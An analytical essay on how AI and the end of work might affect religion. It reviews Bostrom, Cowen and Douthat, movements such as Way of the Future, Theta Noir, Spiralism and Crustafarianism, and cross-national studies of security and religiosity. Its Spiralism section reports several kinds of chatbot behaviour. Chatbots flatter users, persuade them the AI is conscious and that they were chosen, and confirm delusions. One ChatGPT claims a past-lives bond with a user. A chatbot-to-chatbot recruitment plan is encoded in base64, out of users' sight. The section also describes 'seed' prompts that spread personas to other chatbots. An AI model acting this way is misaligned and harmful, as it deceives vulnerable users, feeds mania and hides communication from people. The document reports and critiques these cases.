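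A harder problem arises when tiny robots can exercise people's muscles while they sleep and brain editing can teach them a language without study. People could still go to the gym or an evening class, but they would no longer need to. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical necessities, even brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape. Jahoda had earlier made a similar point about jobs.

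Bostrom thinks people could still lead good lives without work. They could enjoy intense pleasure and contemplate beauty or truth, much as some traditions imagine heaven as the contemplation of God. They could also invent goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. Other purposes would come from existing traditions. If a community wants its members to keep up a tradition themselves, robots performing the rituals would not continue it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the examples of going to church on Easter and fasting on Yom Kippur. Bostrom also told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people may still want a human priest even if a machine could do everything a priest does.

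Even if religious activities would still have a purpose in a world without work, people might not choose them. If technology could produce a feeling of profound meaning on demand, as Bostrom thinks it eventually could, many might never look for it in a church. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten also doubts that religion would survive such a world intact, because vastly more intelligent minds might work out which religion, if any, is true. The rituals would lose their purpose if none is, and going to church could become as routine as paying taxes if one is. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or repent if they could edit out their sinful impulses.

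The question about prayer resembles Norris and Inglehart's remark that factory workers had no reason to pray for output. The question applies most strongly to prayers that ask for something. Believers also pray to thank or praise God, and people with everything they want could still do that, though it is less clear whether they would feel any urgency about it.

### Cowen's prediction of too much meaning

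Cowen disputes that people will run short of meaning. He expects them to rebuild institutions, from universities and film studios to governments, and to do a great deal of new work. He predicts that many will collect data for AI systems or take part in experiments, and that others will move abroad to help foreign countries adopt AI on their own terms. He thinks their problem will be exhaustion, and he expects a life of idle hobbies, such as playing the flute and petting sheep, only in "some very distant future".

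Cowen's forecast also reverses, at least for the young, the argument that people will attend church more as their time becomes less valuable. An 18-year-old who learns to use AI now gets ahead of one who waits until 23, so he expects ambitious young people to work harder than before. In Azzi and Ehrenberg's terms, they would give up more by spending an hour at church. Their time would become less valuable only later, in the long period of leisure that he expects to follow. Any rise in attendance would then come mostly from older people.

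Cowen's objection depends on his view that there will be no mass unemployment. If he is wrong, he gives little reason to think that people without work would have plenty of meaning in their lives. Even without mass unemployment, he thinks that about two-thirds of the well-educated professionals who now prosper by following the rules could lose their position over 20 to 25 years. These are much the same people whom *AI as Liberation* expects to rediscover God. Cowen jokes that they will go to Houston as middle managers on $300,000 a year. They would still have a job and a secure income, so poverty and idleness could not explain why they became more religious, if they did. Lost status would be a likelier reason.

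## Why devotion may turn to AI itself, and the movements that exist

Writers who predict a religious revival assume that people in search of meaning will turn to existing religions. Others expect people to keep wanting guidance, comfort and contact with something greater than themselves, but to seek them from an AI that seems to know everything and answers at once. This could happen without anyone losing a job, so it could start long before paid work ends. A few small movements of this kind already exist.

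### What makes AI a candidate for worship

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars and founded the first known church of AI, compares AI directly to God. In 2023 he spoke of "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might guide people as God would, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. AI systems make many mistakes, but someone who asks a chatbot about a dead parent at three in the morning may care less about how often it is wrong than about getting a kind answer immediately.

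In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, the religion scholar Morgan Shipley (2026) cites Pew survey figures showing that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. He thinks AI is moving into roles once filled by therapists, spiritual advisers and religious communities. In *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, he writes that it can work like such a leader without founding a church or gathering disciples. The survey figures don't show that AI is filling a religious role, since many people who ask a chatbot for support might otherwise have phoned a friend rather than a priest.

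The anthropologist Beth Singler, of the University of Zurich, has studied how people talk about AI in religious terms. One of her examples is the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which *Prompts and Prayers* (Chereș, Groza and colleagues, 2026) interprets as treating a program's output as though it had divine authority. Singler also sees old religious patterns in online forums where people discuss AI bringing about the end of the world. She thinks AI spirituality could become mainstream partly because it needs no priest. According to Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025), anyone can type the same prompt and have much the same experience. Sceptics may also find it easier to wonder whether a machine is conscious than to accept a theological claim.

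Singler expects such movements to be volatile for the same reason. Religions used to take centuries to develop, but an AI spirituality can now spread overnight through social media and cryptocurrency markets. People can join without going through a priest, and they can leave just as easily because no priest notices when they stop coming.

Norris and Inglehart would probably question whether people would still want religion. If religion mainly relieves anxiety about survival, a machine that cures diseases and ends poverty would remove that anxiety, and few people would need to worship the machine either. Inglehart's other idea, that people always want a coherent system of beliefs, makes devotion to AI more plausible. Fear does too, because existential security covers more than income, and people who have everything they need might still feel threatened by a machine they cannot control.

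### Douthat's three futures

In 2026, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat sketched three ways AI could affect religion. In one, AI helps atheism by leading people to conclude that their minds are only computers and give up the idea of a soul. In another, thinking machines make human consciousness seem more mysterious, and religion attracts people who want to insist that humans are special. Mystical experience also becomes more appealing because a computer can't imitate it.

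Douthat also describes a future between these, in which AI mostly leaves people unsure and they become "mysterian", neither clearly atheist nor devout. He says Silicon Valley often strikes him this way, with people who officially believe only in matter dabbling in Buddhist metaphysics, consulting Catholic priests or adopting cultish attitudes towards what they are building.

Douthat's main example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, a famous atheist, who wrote an essay about conversations in which he tested whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude seemed conscious. Its replies astonished him. Douthat expects less sceptical people to treat strong AI as the ancients treated an oracle or a sphinx, with supernatural awe and no clear idea of what they are dealing with.

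He also presents a dilemma for materialists. If Claude is conscious, engineers have built a conscious mind without knowing how consciousness works. If it isn't, then intelligence doesn't require consciousness, and it is hard to explain why humans evolved it. One possible answer is that consciousness is a by-product of the way brains in particular process information. And a puzzle about consciousness need not make anyone religious. Douthat's middle future would show up in surveys as more people answering "don't know" about God or the soul, with little change in religious attendance.

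### Four things that people call AI religion

Worship is the clearest case of devotion to AI. A worshipper treats an existing or expected AI as a god and tries to honour it or win its favour.

A user can believe that a chatbot is conscious without worshipping it, as many people do with their dogs. The belief becomes religious, or nearly so, when the user also thinks that the chatbot is revealing hidden truths about the universe or has chosen them for a mission.

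Parody and art can look like worship to an outsider. Someone who writes a hymn to a machine may be sincere, joking, or making a point about technology companies, and may not be sure which.

Critics also use the word "religion" for the secular expectation that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Greg Epstein, who wrote a book calling technology the world's most powerful religion, points to the language of technology leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman described his company's product as "magic intelligence in the sky", according to the Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* (2024). The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts a "Singularity", when AI overtakes people, and others have compared it to the end times and the resurrection of the dead.

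The resemblance is real, but it is limited to the shape of the story. Events can confirm or refute a forecast about machines, and someone can accept it without praying, joining anything or feeling comforted. Most people who expect superintelligence would not be more religious for it by the usual survey measures. Counting them as believers would make AI religion look enormous, and the count would be useless for testing whether devotion is moving from God to machines.

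### Way of the Future

Levandowski founded Way of the Future in California in 2015 to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". He said in 2017 that the idea had to spread before the technology did. He favoured worship partly as a precaution. According to EnterpriseAM, he believes AI will become sentient and people will then have no say in how it develops, so they should make themselves endearing enough that it wants to look after them. A theory that traces religion to insecurity would predict this kind of devotion, except that here the danger comes from the god itself.

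In February 2021 he closed the church and gave its funds, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. The sum had barely changed since 2017, so the church had apparently collected and spent little. He relaunched the church in November 2023 and said that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. That figure is his own, and it doesn't separate regular participants from people who only signed up.

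### Theta Noir

Theta Noir began as an art project. It calls itself a "visionary collective", and its members include researchers, developers and artists, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Spirituality*. Its deity, MENA, is a future AI at least as capable as a human mind. MENA is supposed to end inequality and embody all living and non-living things, and followers venerate it with coded liturgies and multimedia ceremonies.

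Singler interviewed one of the founders, Mika Johnson, for a 2025 book on religion and AI. In *AI nature cult*, Coyne quotes him as expecting evidence of intelligence in fungi, trees and whole ecosystems. Johnson rejects the idea, common among people who hope to upload their minds, that humans would want to live on without their bodies. He seems to value AI largely as a way to communicate with the rest of nature. Coyne notes that the group offers no theory of how this would work.

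Theta Noir is hard to classify because it began in art. A ceremony can be a performance for some people there and worship for others, as a sung mass can be for a choir of atheists and Catholics. Without a count of members or interviews with ordinary ones, nobody can say how many people sincerely expect MENA.

### How a Spiralist belief forms

Spiralism has no founder. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the software engineer Adele Lopez (2025) gave the name to a set of mystical ideas that she kept finding in Reddit posts people had written with chatbots. The Spiral stands for the unity, self-awareness and growth of AI. The posts call an AI's self-awareness "the Flame", its human partner a "Flamebearer", and the loss of memory between conversations an "Ache". Lopez wasn't sure whether the posts shared a doctrine or only themes.

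Such a belief usually grows out of long, personal conversations in which the user asks a chatbot about its identity or consciousness, but it can also start during ordinary work. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), a screenwriter recalls using ChatGPT to outline scripts in the spring of 2025 when it wrote, "I have been with you through lifetimes, I am your scribe". She thought this was crazy, but ChatGPT elaborated on the claim in further messages, giving her age as 42,000, and she spent two months absorbed in it. Her private belief about past lives and a soulmate was not necessarily Spiralism, but it also began in conversation with a chatbot.

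Next, the chatbot's messages usually persuade the user that it is conscious and that the user is special for having discovered this, according to Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. A lasting relationship follows. Users call the pair a "dyad" and often name the AI's persona. Lopez found that many then introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto, mostly written by the AI. Their earlier interests disappeared from their accounts, and some eventually posted only the AI's text.

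It is still uncertain why chatbots produced these themes. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT known for flattering people. She suspected an update OpenAI released on 27 March. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), she later got similar output from a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, so that model can't have copied it from Spiralist posts. Anthropic's researchers found that emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved models away from their usual assistant character far more than coding and writing tasks did.

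A June 2026 review of delusions associated with AI proposed an "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot mirrors the user's language, gives increasingly personal replies, and confirms unsupported beliefs where a friend might object. The review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing.

### How Spiralism spreads

Some users go on to organize a project. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote in March 2026, puts the share at about 30%, whereas her earlier post said such projects developed very consistently. Users set up forums and websites, publish manifestos, campaign for AI rights or post "seeds", short prompts meant to make another person's chatbot adopt a similar persona. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, about half worked. Users also make "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it in another company's model.

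Seeds can spread without anyone planning it. If 100 people try each of two prompts, and five repost the first while twenty repost the second, the second will soon be much more common, whatever its content. A reader of Lopez's post compared this to a chain letter. Lopez treats the personas as agents with interests of their own, but the prompts would spread the same way if the personas had none.

The most elaborate recruiting plan she found was in a conversation that two users had relayed between their chatbots. The conversation had switched to base64, a standard text encoding that people can't read at a glance, so the users probably no longer knew what they were posting. The decoded text forbade killing and coercion, proposed three posts a day on X and one comment a day on Reddit, and included invented roles for recruits, such as "Glyph Seeder" and "Continuity Scribe".

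Spiralist evangelism was not very successful. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many Spiralist accounts attracted little or no response, and that some posts seemed to be aimed more at the training data of future models than at human readers. CivAI notes that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed, so most Spiralists were probably drawn in by using the same product rather than converted by other Spiralists.

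A reader asked Lopez whether "parasitic" was the right word, since users might be trying to help what they believed to be suffering fellow beings. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of their motivation. She thought most of them felt energized and hopeful because they believed a new era was beginning and they were special for having joined it early. If she is right, Spiralism supplied two of the things that Jahoda said people get from a job, a shared purpose and a kind of status, but it was much worse at providing company.

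### What is known about harm

Lopez thinks most Spiral personas harm their users by encouraging false beliefs, pushing them towards mania and keeping them hooked on the chatbot. Few of her cases involved full psychosis, and some were benign. She reports cases ranging from a persona that prevented a suicide to one that caused a suicide. When readers objected that she had not shown most cases were harmful, she agreed that the question needed proper research. She worked from public posts, which reveal little about a user's sleep, marriage or medical history.

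One reader described his own episode, which lasted from April to late June. He felt almost high, had more energy and less appetite, and was convinced that the AI was connected directly to his brain. Another reader told him this was textbook mania and urged him to see a psychologist.

The most serious reports concern AI delusions in general. The Human Line, a support group for people who have had them and for their relatives, had around 200 members when Michigan Public (2026) reported on it. The worst stories involved involuntary hospitalization and broken marriages. These stories show how severe the harm can be, but because people join a support group after something has gone wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. They also can't establish that a chatbot caused an illness that might have appeared anyway.

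People do recover, including one user who had believed for six months that his AI might be conscious, until a newer model from another company challenged the idea. CivAI adds that calling people psychotic doesn't help. One user said he now talked almost only to AI because others had bullied him online.

### Crustafarianism and the AI agents

Crustafarianism arose on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out tasks as well as produce text. The site opened at the end of January 2026 and invited humans only to observe. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that within four days the site had 1.5 million registered accounts and more than 2.3 million comments. Some agents wrote scriptures for a "Church of Molt", in which a crustacean shedding its shell stands for the renewal of an AI's identity.

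*Anden i maskinen* (2026), in the Swedish magazine Fokus, lists the Church of Molt with Way of the Future and Theta Noir as new movements that worship AI as a god. The Institute for Family Studies calls the Church of Molt a "meme religion", which seems more accurate. The lobsters and the pun on Rastafarianism suggest a joke. The language models behind the agents were trained on much human writing about religion, including parodies. A person sets up each agent and can tell it what to post, so it's unclear how much of the scripture the agents produced unprompted.

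The 1.5 million accounts are irrelevant to where human devotion will go. They belonged to agents across the whole network, most of which had nothing to do with the church, and one person can run many agents. Fans who enjoy the joke are not adherents, but Crustafarianism would count as an AI-centred movement if people began to live by its texts. That is conceivable, since Spiralists already follow texts that a chatbot wrote.

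### Other groups

People use these labels loosely, including for groups on the edge of the subject. Followers of the Turing Church believe that the world may be a simulation and that an "operator God" runs it like a system administrator, so their god is more like a programmer than a program. Other people became fascinated by Leilan, a video-game character whom an older version of ChatGPT tended to portray as a mother goddess when users typed a particular odd word. By late 2024 speculators were trading a Leilan cryptocurrency, so some of the interest was presumably financial.

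The Zizians are a violent network in the United States. Denison Forum's *AI-worshiping churches, Spiralism, and Zizians* (2026) links them to six deaths and relays the terrorism expert Jason Blazakis's account of their beliefs. He says they expect a superintelligence to determine the fate of all life, and think it is acceptable to use violence now to affect what kind of AI it becomes. As he describes them, they want to influence a future AI, not worship it, so they are an extreme case of the secular expectation. Blazakis also counts Way of the Future and Theta Noir as forms of Spiralism, although Way of the Future is ten years older than the posts to which Lopez gave that name.

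Tangermann (2026), in *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God*, reported a rumour circulating in Silicon Valley in September 2026 that some engineers at Anthropic were worshipping Claude. The rumour is some indication of what people in the industry find believable, but it isn't evidence that such a group exists.

### What people write on Reddit

People can think of AI in religious terms without joining a movement. Chereș and colleagues looked for this in six Reddit communities, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity. They searched for phrases under four headings: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. For each heading, they collected the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant communities and up to ten comments on each post, 2,051 texts in total.

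A language model, Llama 3 8B, then extracted 7,857 "religious or spiritual points" from the texts. A program repeatedly merged the most similar points, and the model wrote a summary of each merged group. This produced 29 trees, each with a general theme at the top and the original points at the bottom. The researchers labelled the main groups with parts of a religion, such as miracles, evil, prophets and life after death.

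Salvation was a prominent theme. Users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, and some who had simulated conversations with dead relatives called the experience a blessing. Prophecy appeared in talk of a "Rapture of the Nerds" and in the habit of treating experts' warnings about AI as revelations. Demonization came largely from Christians, some of whom expected AI to produce the Antichrist or the Mark of the Beast from the Book of Revelation. There were also everyday rituals, such as saying "please" to a chatbot, and one user joked that his good manners would save him when the AI revolution came.

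Chereș and colleagues conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI, but their method can't establish this. They say that users' religious vocabulary confirms their interpretation, but they were bound to find such vocabulary because they collected only texts that matched phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI". Other search phrases, such as "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", would match texts by people with no religious interest. The count of nearly four spiritual points per text is also weak evidence, because the model that analysed the texts had been told to look for them.

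The study is most useful as a catalogue of the religious stories people adapt to AI, including hostile ones. It cannot show how common these ideas are, whether the writers meant them, or whether anyone acted on them. Sincerity is especially hard to judge on a site where readers vote jokes to the top.

### Does losing work lead people to these movements?

Levandowski apparently thinks that worry about AI and jobs might draw people to his church, Way of the Future. When he relaunched it, he asked how someone in rural America would relate to AI and what it would mean for their job, and he presented the church as an answer, according to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*. His remarks don't show whether the people he hoped to attract actually came.

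The best available description of adherents is Lopez's list of what seemed to make Spiralism more likely: use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. Job loss isn't on the list, and she found adherents from all walks of life, including homeless addicts and successful developers. But she didn't measure employment, and people who had just lost their jobs might not mention it in posts about Spiralism. Her list is an impression from reading accounts, and she had no comparison group of chatbot users who never became Spiralists.

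Judging roughly by timing, product changes explain the rise and fall of Spiralism much better than changes in the job market do. Spiralism surged within a few weeks in April 2025, far faster than employment changes, and shrank after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Over roughly the year in which it declined, the employment shortfall that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measured among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI kept widening. Job loss could still have had a small effect that this comparison would miss.

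Free time might matter even if despair doesn't, because these beliefs usually form over long conversations and a person without a job has more hours for them. Like Azzi and Ehrenberg's argument about church attendance, this one is about time, so it would apply to secure people without work as well as to poor ones. But the man who described his three-month episode mentioned losing sleep because of work, so he evidently had a job.

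Some Reddit users who used religious language about AI wanted work to end. They imagined a superintelligence that would abolish scarcity and labour, and one joked that he would gladly serve AI overlords if he could follow his passion without working. They saw the end of jobs as part of the salvation AI would bring. That promise might attract fewer people once jobs had ended, much as a campaign loses supporters when it wins. To find out whether people join these movements because they are unemployed, researchers would have to ask adherents what work and income they had before joining, and compare them with people of the same age who used chatbots as heavily but did not join.

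### How large the movements are, and how large they would have to be

After recording 115 cases of Spiralism on Reddit, Lopez guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. She later estimated that there were around 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. If 500 million people used chatbots that year, that would be one user in 50,000.

The figure has probably fallen since. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it permanently in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), though more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save it (Small, 2026). Many of them were mourning it as a friend or lover rather than as a god. Spiralist posts then dropped sharply, but about half of the accounts that Lopez first recorded were still devoted to the subject in August 2026.

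That half carried on after the product ended, some of them by moving their personas to other models. The outbreak therefore did not depend wholly on one product. New religions often lose most of their early followers and survive through a committed minority.

A religious movement's small size at the start is weak evidence of how large it will become. Six men formally organized the Mormon church in 1830. Ten years later it had about 17,000 members, not many more than Spiralism at its peak, and it now has more than 17 million. But by 1840 the Mormons were building their own town in Illinois, and families had given up farms and crossed several states to live there. Posting a chatbot's manifesto takes almost no effort, so 10,000 Spiralists represent much less commitment than 10,000 Mormons did.

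The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40% per decade. At that rate, a movement of 10,000 people would grow to about 290,000 in a century. It would have to grow by about 35% every year for 30 years to reach 80 million, roughly 1% of today's world population, by the late 2050s. Singler may be right that online movements can grow that fast for a while. Spiralism evidently did in 2025, but only for months.

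AI devotion would also have to be widespread to offset the decline in religion. The share of American adults who call religion important has fallen 17 points since 2015, which amounts to about 45 million people. There were about 10,000 Spiralists worldwide.

For a movement to grow like this, members would have to recruit other members instead of waiting for a chatbot to produce new ones. They would have to stay when a company changed its model, and bring up children in the faith, since most people acquire their religion from their parents. People would eventually name it as their religion in censuses. The kind of devotion that Douthat and Shipley describe might never show up in a census. Millions of people could consult an AI every night the way others pray, and still tell an interviewer that they were Catholic or had no religion.

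## Do countries become less religious as they become more secure?

AI-centred movements are too new and too small to show what abundance does to religion. Established religions offer better evidence, because many countries have become much richer and safer over the decades that surveys cover. If security weakens religion, a country should become less religious as it becomes more secure. Finding that secure countries are less religious than insecure ones isn't enough, because that difference may have older causes.

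### The gap between secure and insecure countries

The gap is well established. According to Molteni, Norris and Inglehart found more attendance and prayer in countries with more inequality, illiteracy and infant deaths and a larger rural population, and less in countries with higher incomes, more schooling and more doctors. The sociologists Stijn Ruiter and Frank van Tubergen studied 136,600 people in 60 countries and attributed almost 40% of the variation in attendance to the country people live in, according to British Religion in Numbers' *Religious Attendance in Cross-National Perspective*.

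*Human Security and Religious Change* (Zhirkov and Inglehart, 2019) estimated how much less religious secure societies are. Its index of religiosity, from 0 to 100, combined survey questions about attendance, the importance of religion, the importance of God and whether people considered themselves religious. The surveys covered 65 societies between 1981 and 2014, and the main measure of security was infant mortality in the early 1990s. At the start of the period, the most secure societies (about 4 infant deaths per 1,000 births) scored about 29 points lower than the least secure (about 126 deaths), after allowing for communist rule and the main religion. By 2014 the gap had grown by 10 points.

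Rich countries were much less religious than poor ones at the start, but GDP per head did not reliably predict which countries would then become less religious. Zhirkov and Inglehart think infant mortality is a better measure of security because it also reflects health care and war. If they are right, AI would have to improve people's lives to weaken religion, and raising national income alone would not be enough.

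In these results, religion declined faster in countries that were already secure. The analysis used only one measurement of security per country, so it couldn't test whether rising security caused the decline. Something else that secure countries had in common around 1990, such as large universities, could have produced the same trend.

### Following the same countries over time

Danes have long been less religious than Poles, partly for reasons that go back to the Reformation. Comparing Denmark in 2014 with Denmark in 2002 removes such old differences, as a panel survey does by interviewing the same people repeatedly. Studies that follow countries over time are therefore a better test of whether security makes countries less religious, but the main ones disagree.

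Van Ingen and Moor (2015), in *Explanations of changes in church attendance between 1970 and 2009*, followed 51 mostly Western countries. Attendance fell as GDP and life expectancy rose, but changes in social benefits made no difference. Inequality had an effect in the 1970s and 1980s but not after 1990.

Te Grotenhuis, Scholte and colleagues (2015), in *The Between and Within Effects of Social Security on Church Attendance*, studied nine affluent European countries from 1980 to 1998. When governments spent more on social security, church attendance fell in some countries and rose in others, and the average effect was zero. Economic growth did seem to reduce attendance.

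Storm (2017), in *Does Economic Insecurity Predict Religiosity?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using European Social Survey interviews with more than 280,000 people in 31 countries between 2002 and 2014. Economic growth did not predict religious decline, but higher welfare spending predicted lower attendance at religious services.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement about growth is smaller than it looks. Storm first found, much as the others had, that religiosity fell as GDP rose. The link disappeared when she added the calendar year to her model, which removes any steady trend that the countries share. Adding the year is sensible because any two things that steadily rise or fall will appear to be connected, as falling attendance and the spread of mobile phones would have in these years. But if growth weakens religion gradually and everywhere, adding the year also removes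 that real effect.

The 2008 financial crisis offers a check that doesn't depend on this choice. In most of the countries, the economy stagnated or shrank between 2008 and 2010, yet average religiosity kept falling. Storm found no sign that religiosity fell less where the economy did worse. If people's religion responded quickly to the state of the economy, it should have recovered in at least some of these countries.

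Storm thinks the studies of welfare spending got different results because they covered different countries and years. The 28 countries for which she had full data included Bulgaria, Estonia and Hungary, whose welfare states differ from Sweden's far more than the welfare states of nine rich countries differ from one another. The effect she found was also small. When a government spent an extra 1% of GDP on benefits, the share of adults attending religious services at least monthly was about half a percentage point lower. At that rate, a basic income that cost an extra 10% of GDP would lower monthly attendance by about five percentage points.

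Her measure of welfare is also misleading in a recession, when spending on benefits rises as a share of GDP because more people claim them and GDP shrinks. A country in crisis can therefore appear to have become more generous. Her finding fits the idea that congregations partly serve as insurance, especially because welfare spending predicted attendance but not how religious people said they were. But the other two studies found no average effect, so her finding is weak evidence that a basic income would lead people to stop attending church.

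Molteni reviews other studies too, and calls the evidence over time "limited, scattered, and rather inconclusive". In 13 European countries, Jochen Hirschle found that economic growth went with less religious practice but had no effect on religious values. Molteni's own earlier analysis found that human development, inequality and life expectancy could explain why some countries were more religious than others, but changes in them could not explain changes in religiosity within a country.

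Causation may also run the other way. Max Weber argued that Calvinism encouraged hard work and thrift and so helped capitalism grow. Storm notes that Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary found, in more recent data, that rising church attendance tends to slow economic growth, while rising belief in an afterlife tends to speed it up. If religion can both slow and speed growth, a simple correlation between religion and the economy could be larger or smaller than the economy's effect on religion.

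### Prussia, 1886 to 1911

*Not the Opium of the People* (Becker and Woessmann, 2013) compared incomes and Protestant church attendance in up to 175 Prussian counties at six points between 1886 and 1911, a period of rapid industrialization in Germany. Counties with higher incomes had lower attendance, and over the whole period incomes rose as attendance fell. The existential security thesis would predict both patterns.

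Becker and Woessmann then found that attendance did not fall more in the counties where incomes rose more. They also found no link between income and attendance after removing permanent differences between counties and changes common to all of them. Finally, a county's past income did not help predict its later attendance once its past attendance was known, and past attendance did not help predict income either.

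This is strong evidence against a quick effect of income, because all the counties belonged to one state. It is weaker evidence about security, because the method removes changes common to all counties. For example, Germany passed a law in 1889 giving workers old-age pensions. If the pensions made people everywhere feel safer and they stopped going to church as a result, the method would miss that effect.

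| | Places and years | When incomes rose | When welfare spending rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Woessmann | Up to 175 Prussian counties, 1886–1911 | No effect on attendance | Not studied |
| Van Ingen and Moor | 51 mostly Western countries, 1970–2009 | Attendance fell | No effect |
| Te Grotenhuis and colleagues | 9 affluent European countries, 1980–1998 | Attendance fell | Mixed, zero on average |
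| Storm | 28 European countries, 2002–2014 | No effect after allowing for the year | Attendance fell slightly |

All four studies mainly relate attendance to economic conditions at about the same time, whereas the existential security thesis is chiefly about conditions in childhood. Molteni considers this mismatch a weakness of most research on the subject. The studies are therefore much stronger evidence against a fast effect of security on adults than against a slow effect on children.

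### Secure teenagers

Molteni reviews some direct evidence from 26 European countries, where adults who grew up with unemployed parents were more religious than others. However, the research relied on adults' memories, and families in which parents lost their jobs may have differed in other ways.

The National Study of Youth and Religion avoids relying on memory by following people as they grew up. It first interviewed 3,370 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2002 and 2003, asked their parents about household income, and interviewed the young people three more times, the last when they were 23 to 28. An analysis of these interviews covered 2,832 of them, nearly all from Christian families, who did not reject belief in God at the start. At the last interview, about 5% of those from the least secure homes said they did not believe in God, compared with about 11% of those from the most secure homes.

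Parents with high incomes also tend to have more education, which might explain the difference. Accounting for parents' education, the young people's own education, ethnicity, denomination and several other factors reduced the estimated effect by about a third. The young people's own earnings in early adulthood made no difference. This fits the claim that security matters most while people are growing up, although many of the young people were still students or had only just started work.

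But the effect is modest. Even if parental income caused the entire difference, moving every teenager from the least secure homes to the most secure would have raised their rate of disbelief by about six percentage points. Disbelief among all Americans rose from 4% in 1990 to about 23% in 2017, although few families became that much richer. A third of the young people had dropped out by the last round, so many of the missing answers had to be estimated. The effect was also weaker under some statistical methods.

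Parents' attendance at services predicted their children's belief better than income did. Security could still matter, because it may lead parents to attend less often, which could in turn weaken their children's belief. An analysis that holds parents' attendance constant would leave out any effect that reaches children this way.

### Hungry adults

In poorer societies, researchers can study a more basic kind of insecurity, which is worry about having enough food. Purzycki and Bendixen (2024), in *Material insecurity and religiosity*, used interviews from 14 sites around the world, including Fiji and Siberia. People said whether they worried that their household would run short of food in the next month, how often they thought about an important local god, and how often they prayed or performed rituals for it.

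Purzycki and Bendixen first drew a diagram of what they thought caused what. Age, for example, could affect both food supplies and religion, so they had to account for it. They then used their statistical model to predict how religious each person would be with and without worry about food, and averaged the differences. At most sites, worry about food had little effect on how often people thought about the god. It made them think about the god more often at a few sites, including Yasawa in Fiji, and less often on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu.

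*Material insecurity predicts greater commitment* (Baimel, Apicella, Purzycki and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. In this study of 1,820 people in 14 societies, those who were short of food were more committed to moralistic gods, who care how people treat one another, but less committed to local gods and spirits. Hardship may therefore change which gods people turn to without making them more religious overall. If so, ending hunger could weaken a world religion while strengthening a local cult.

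Religion may relieve the worries that surveys ask about, though. Storm found that Europeans who often attended services had slightly less trouble living on their income than others with the same income, and the difference was greater among poor people. A devout farmer with no food stored might therefore tell an interviewer that he isn't worried, which would make insecurity look less closely connected with religion than it is. But the effect in Europe was tiny and probably can't explain why the link went in opposite directions in Fiji and Vanuatu.

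Neither study followed people over time, so they can't show how a person's religiosity would change if they stopped being poor. Still, they make it doubtful that a street vendor who became secure at 40 would soon pray less. Experiments with cash transfers test this more directly.

### Education and religious competition

Education is an obvious alternative to security as the main cause of secularization. Countries usually build schools and universities as they grow richer, and in van Ingen and Moor's study the expansion of higher education predicted falling attendance better than any other factor. One explanation is that education teaches people to question what they were told as children.

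Evidence about individuals doesn't support that explanation very well. Purzycki and Bendixen found that people with more years of school were slightly more religiously committed at most of their sites. In the American youth study, a degree made little or no difference to whether people kept believing in God, after accounting for family background. A larger university system could still change a whole society, for instance by changing what teachers and journalists believe. Or it might expand at the same time as something else that weakens religion.

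Stark and Finke's theory of religious competition instead attributes religious decline to state interference with churches. Franck and Iannaccone count the welfare state among the government interventions that reduce attendance under this theory. So even if welfare spending does reduce attendance, that wouldn't show that people went to church because they felt insecure. The state may be competing with churches by offering the same services for free.

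The end of communism was a good test of the theory, because it gave churches across Eastern Europe much more freedom at about the same time. Religion revived strongly in Orthodox countries such as Russia, but Stolz and colleagues find no important revival in traditionally Catholic or Protestant countries such as Poland and the Czech Republic. They attribute the Orthodox revival largely to nationalism, which is a different cause from free competition. The recent decline of religion in the United States is also hard to explain with Stark and Finke's theory, since Americans still have no state church and many denominations to choose from.

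### Replacement of one generation by the next

Many sociologists think that countries secularize mainly because older people die and less religious young people replace them. The three-stage model of Stolz and colleagues describes this process, with religious affiliation declining last. In Denmark, which is near the end of the process, 79% of older adults still have a religious affiliation, and adults under 40 are 26 percentage points less likely to have one, according to Hackett. In Ethiopia, Niger and Mali, young adults are about as religious as their elders, so the process has apparently not begun.

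Stolz and colleagues explain how parents can cause such a decline without rejecting religion. Children are more likely to believe adults who act on what they say, particularly about a god they can't see. If a mother tells her son that Mass matters but rarely goes, he may conclude that it doesn't. The American finding that parents' attendance predicts their children's belief fits this explanation.

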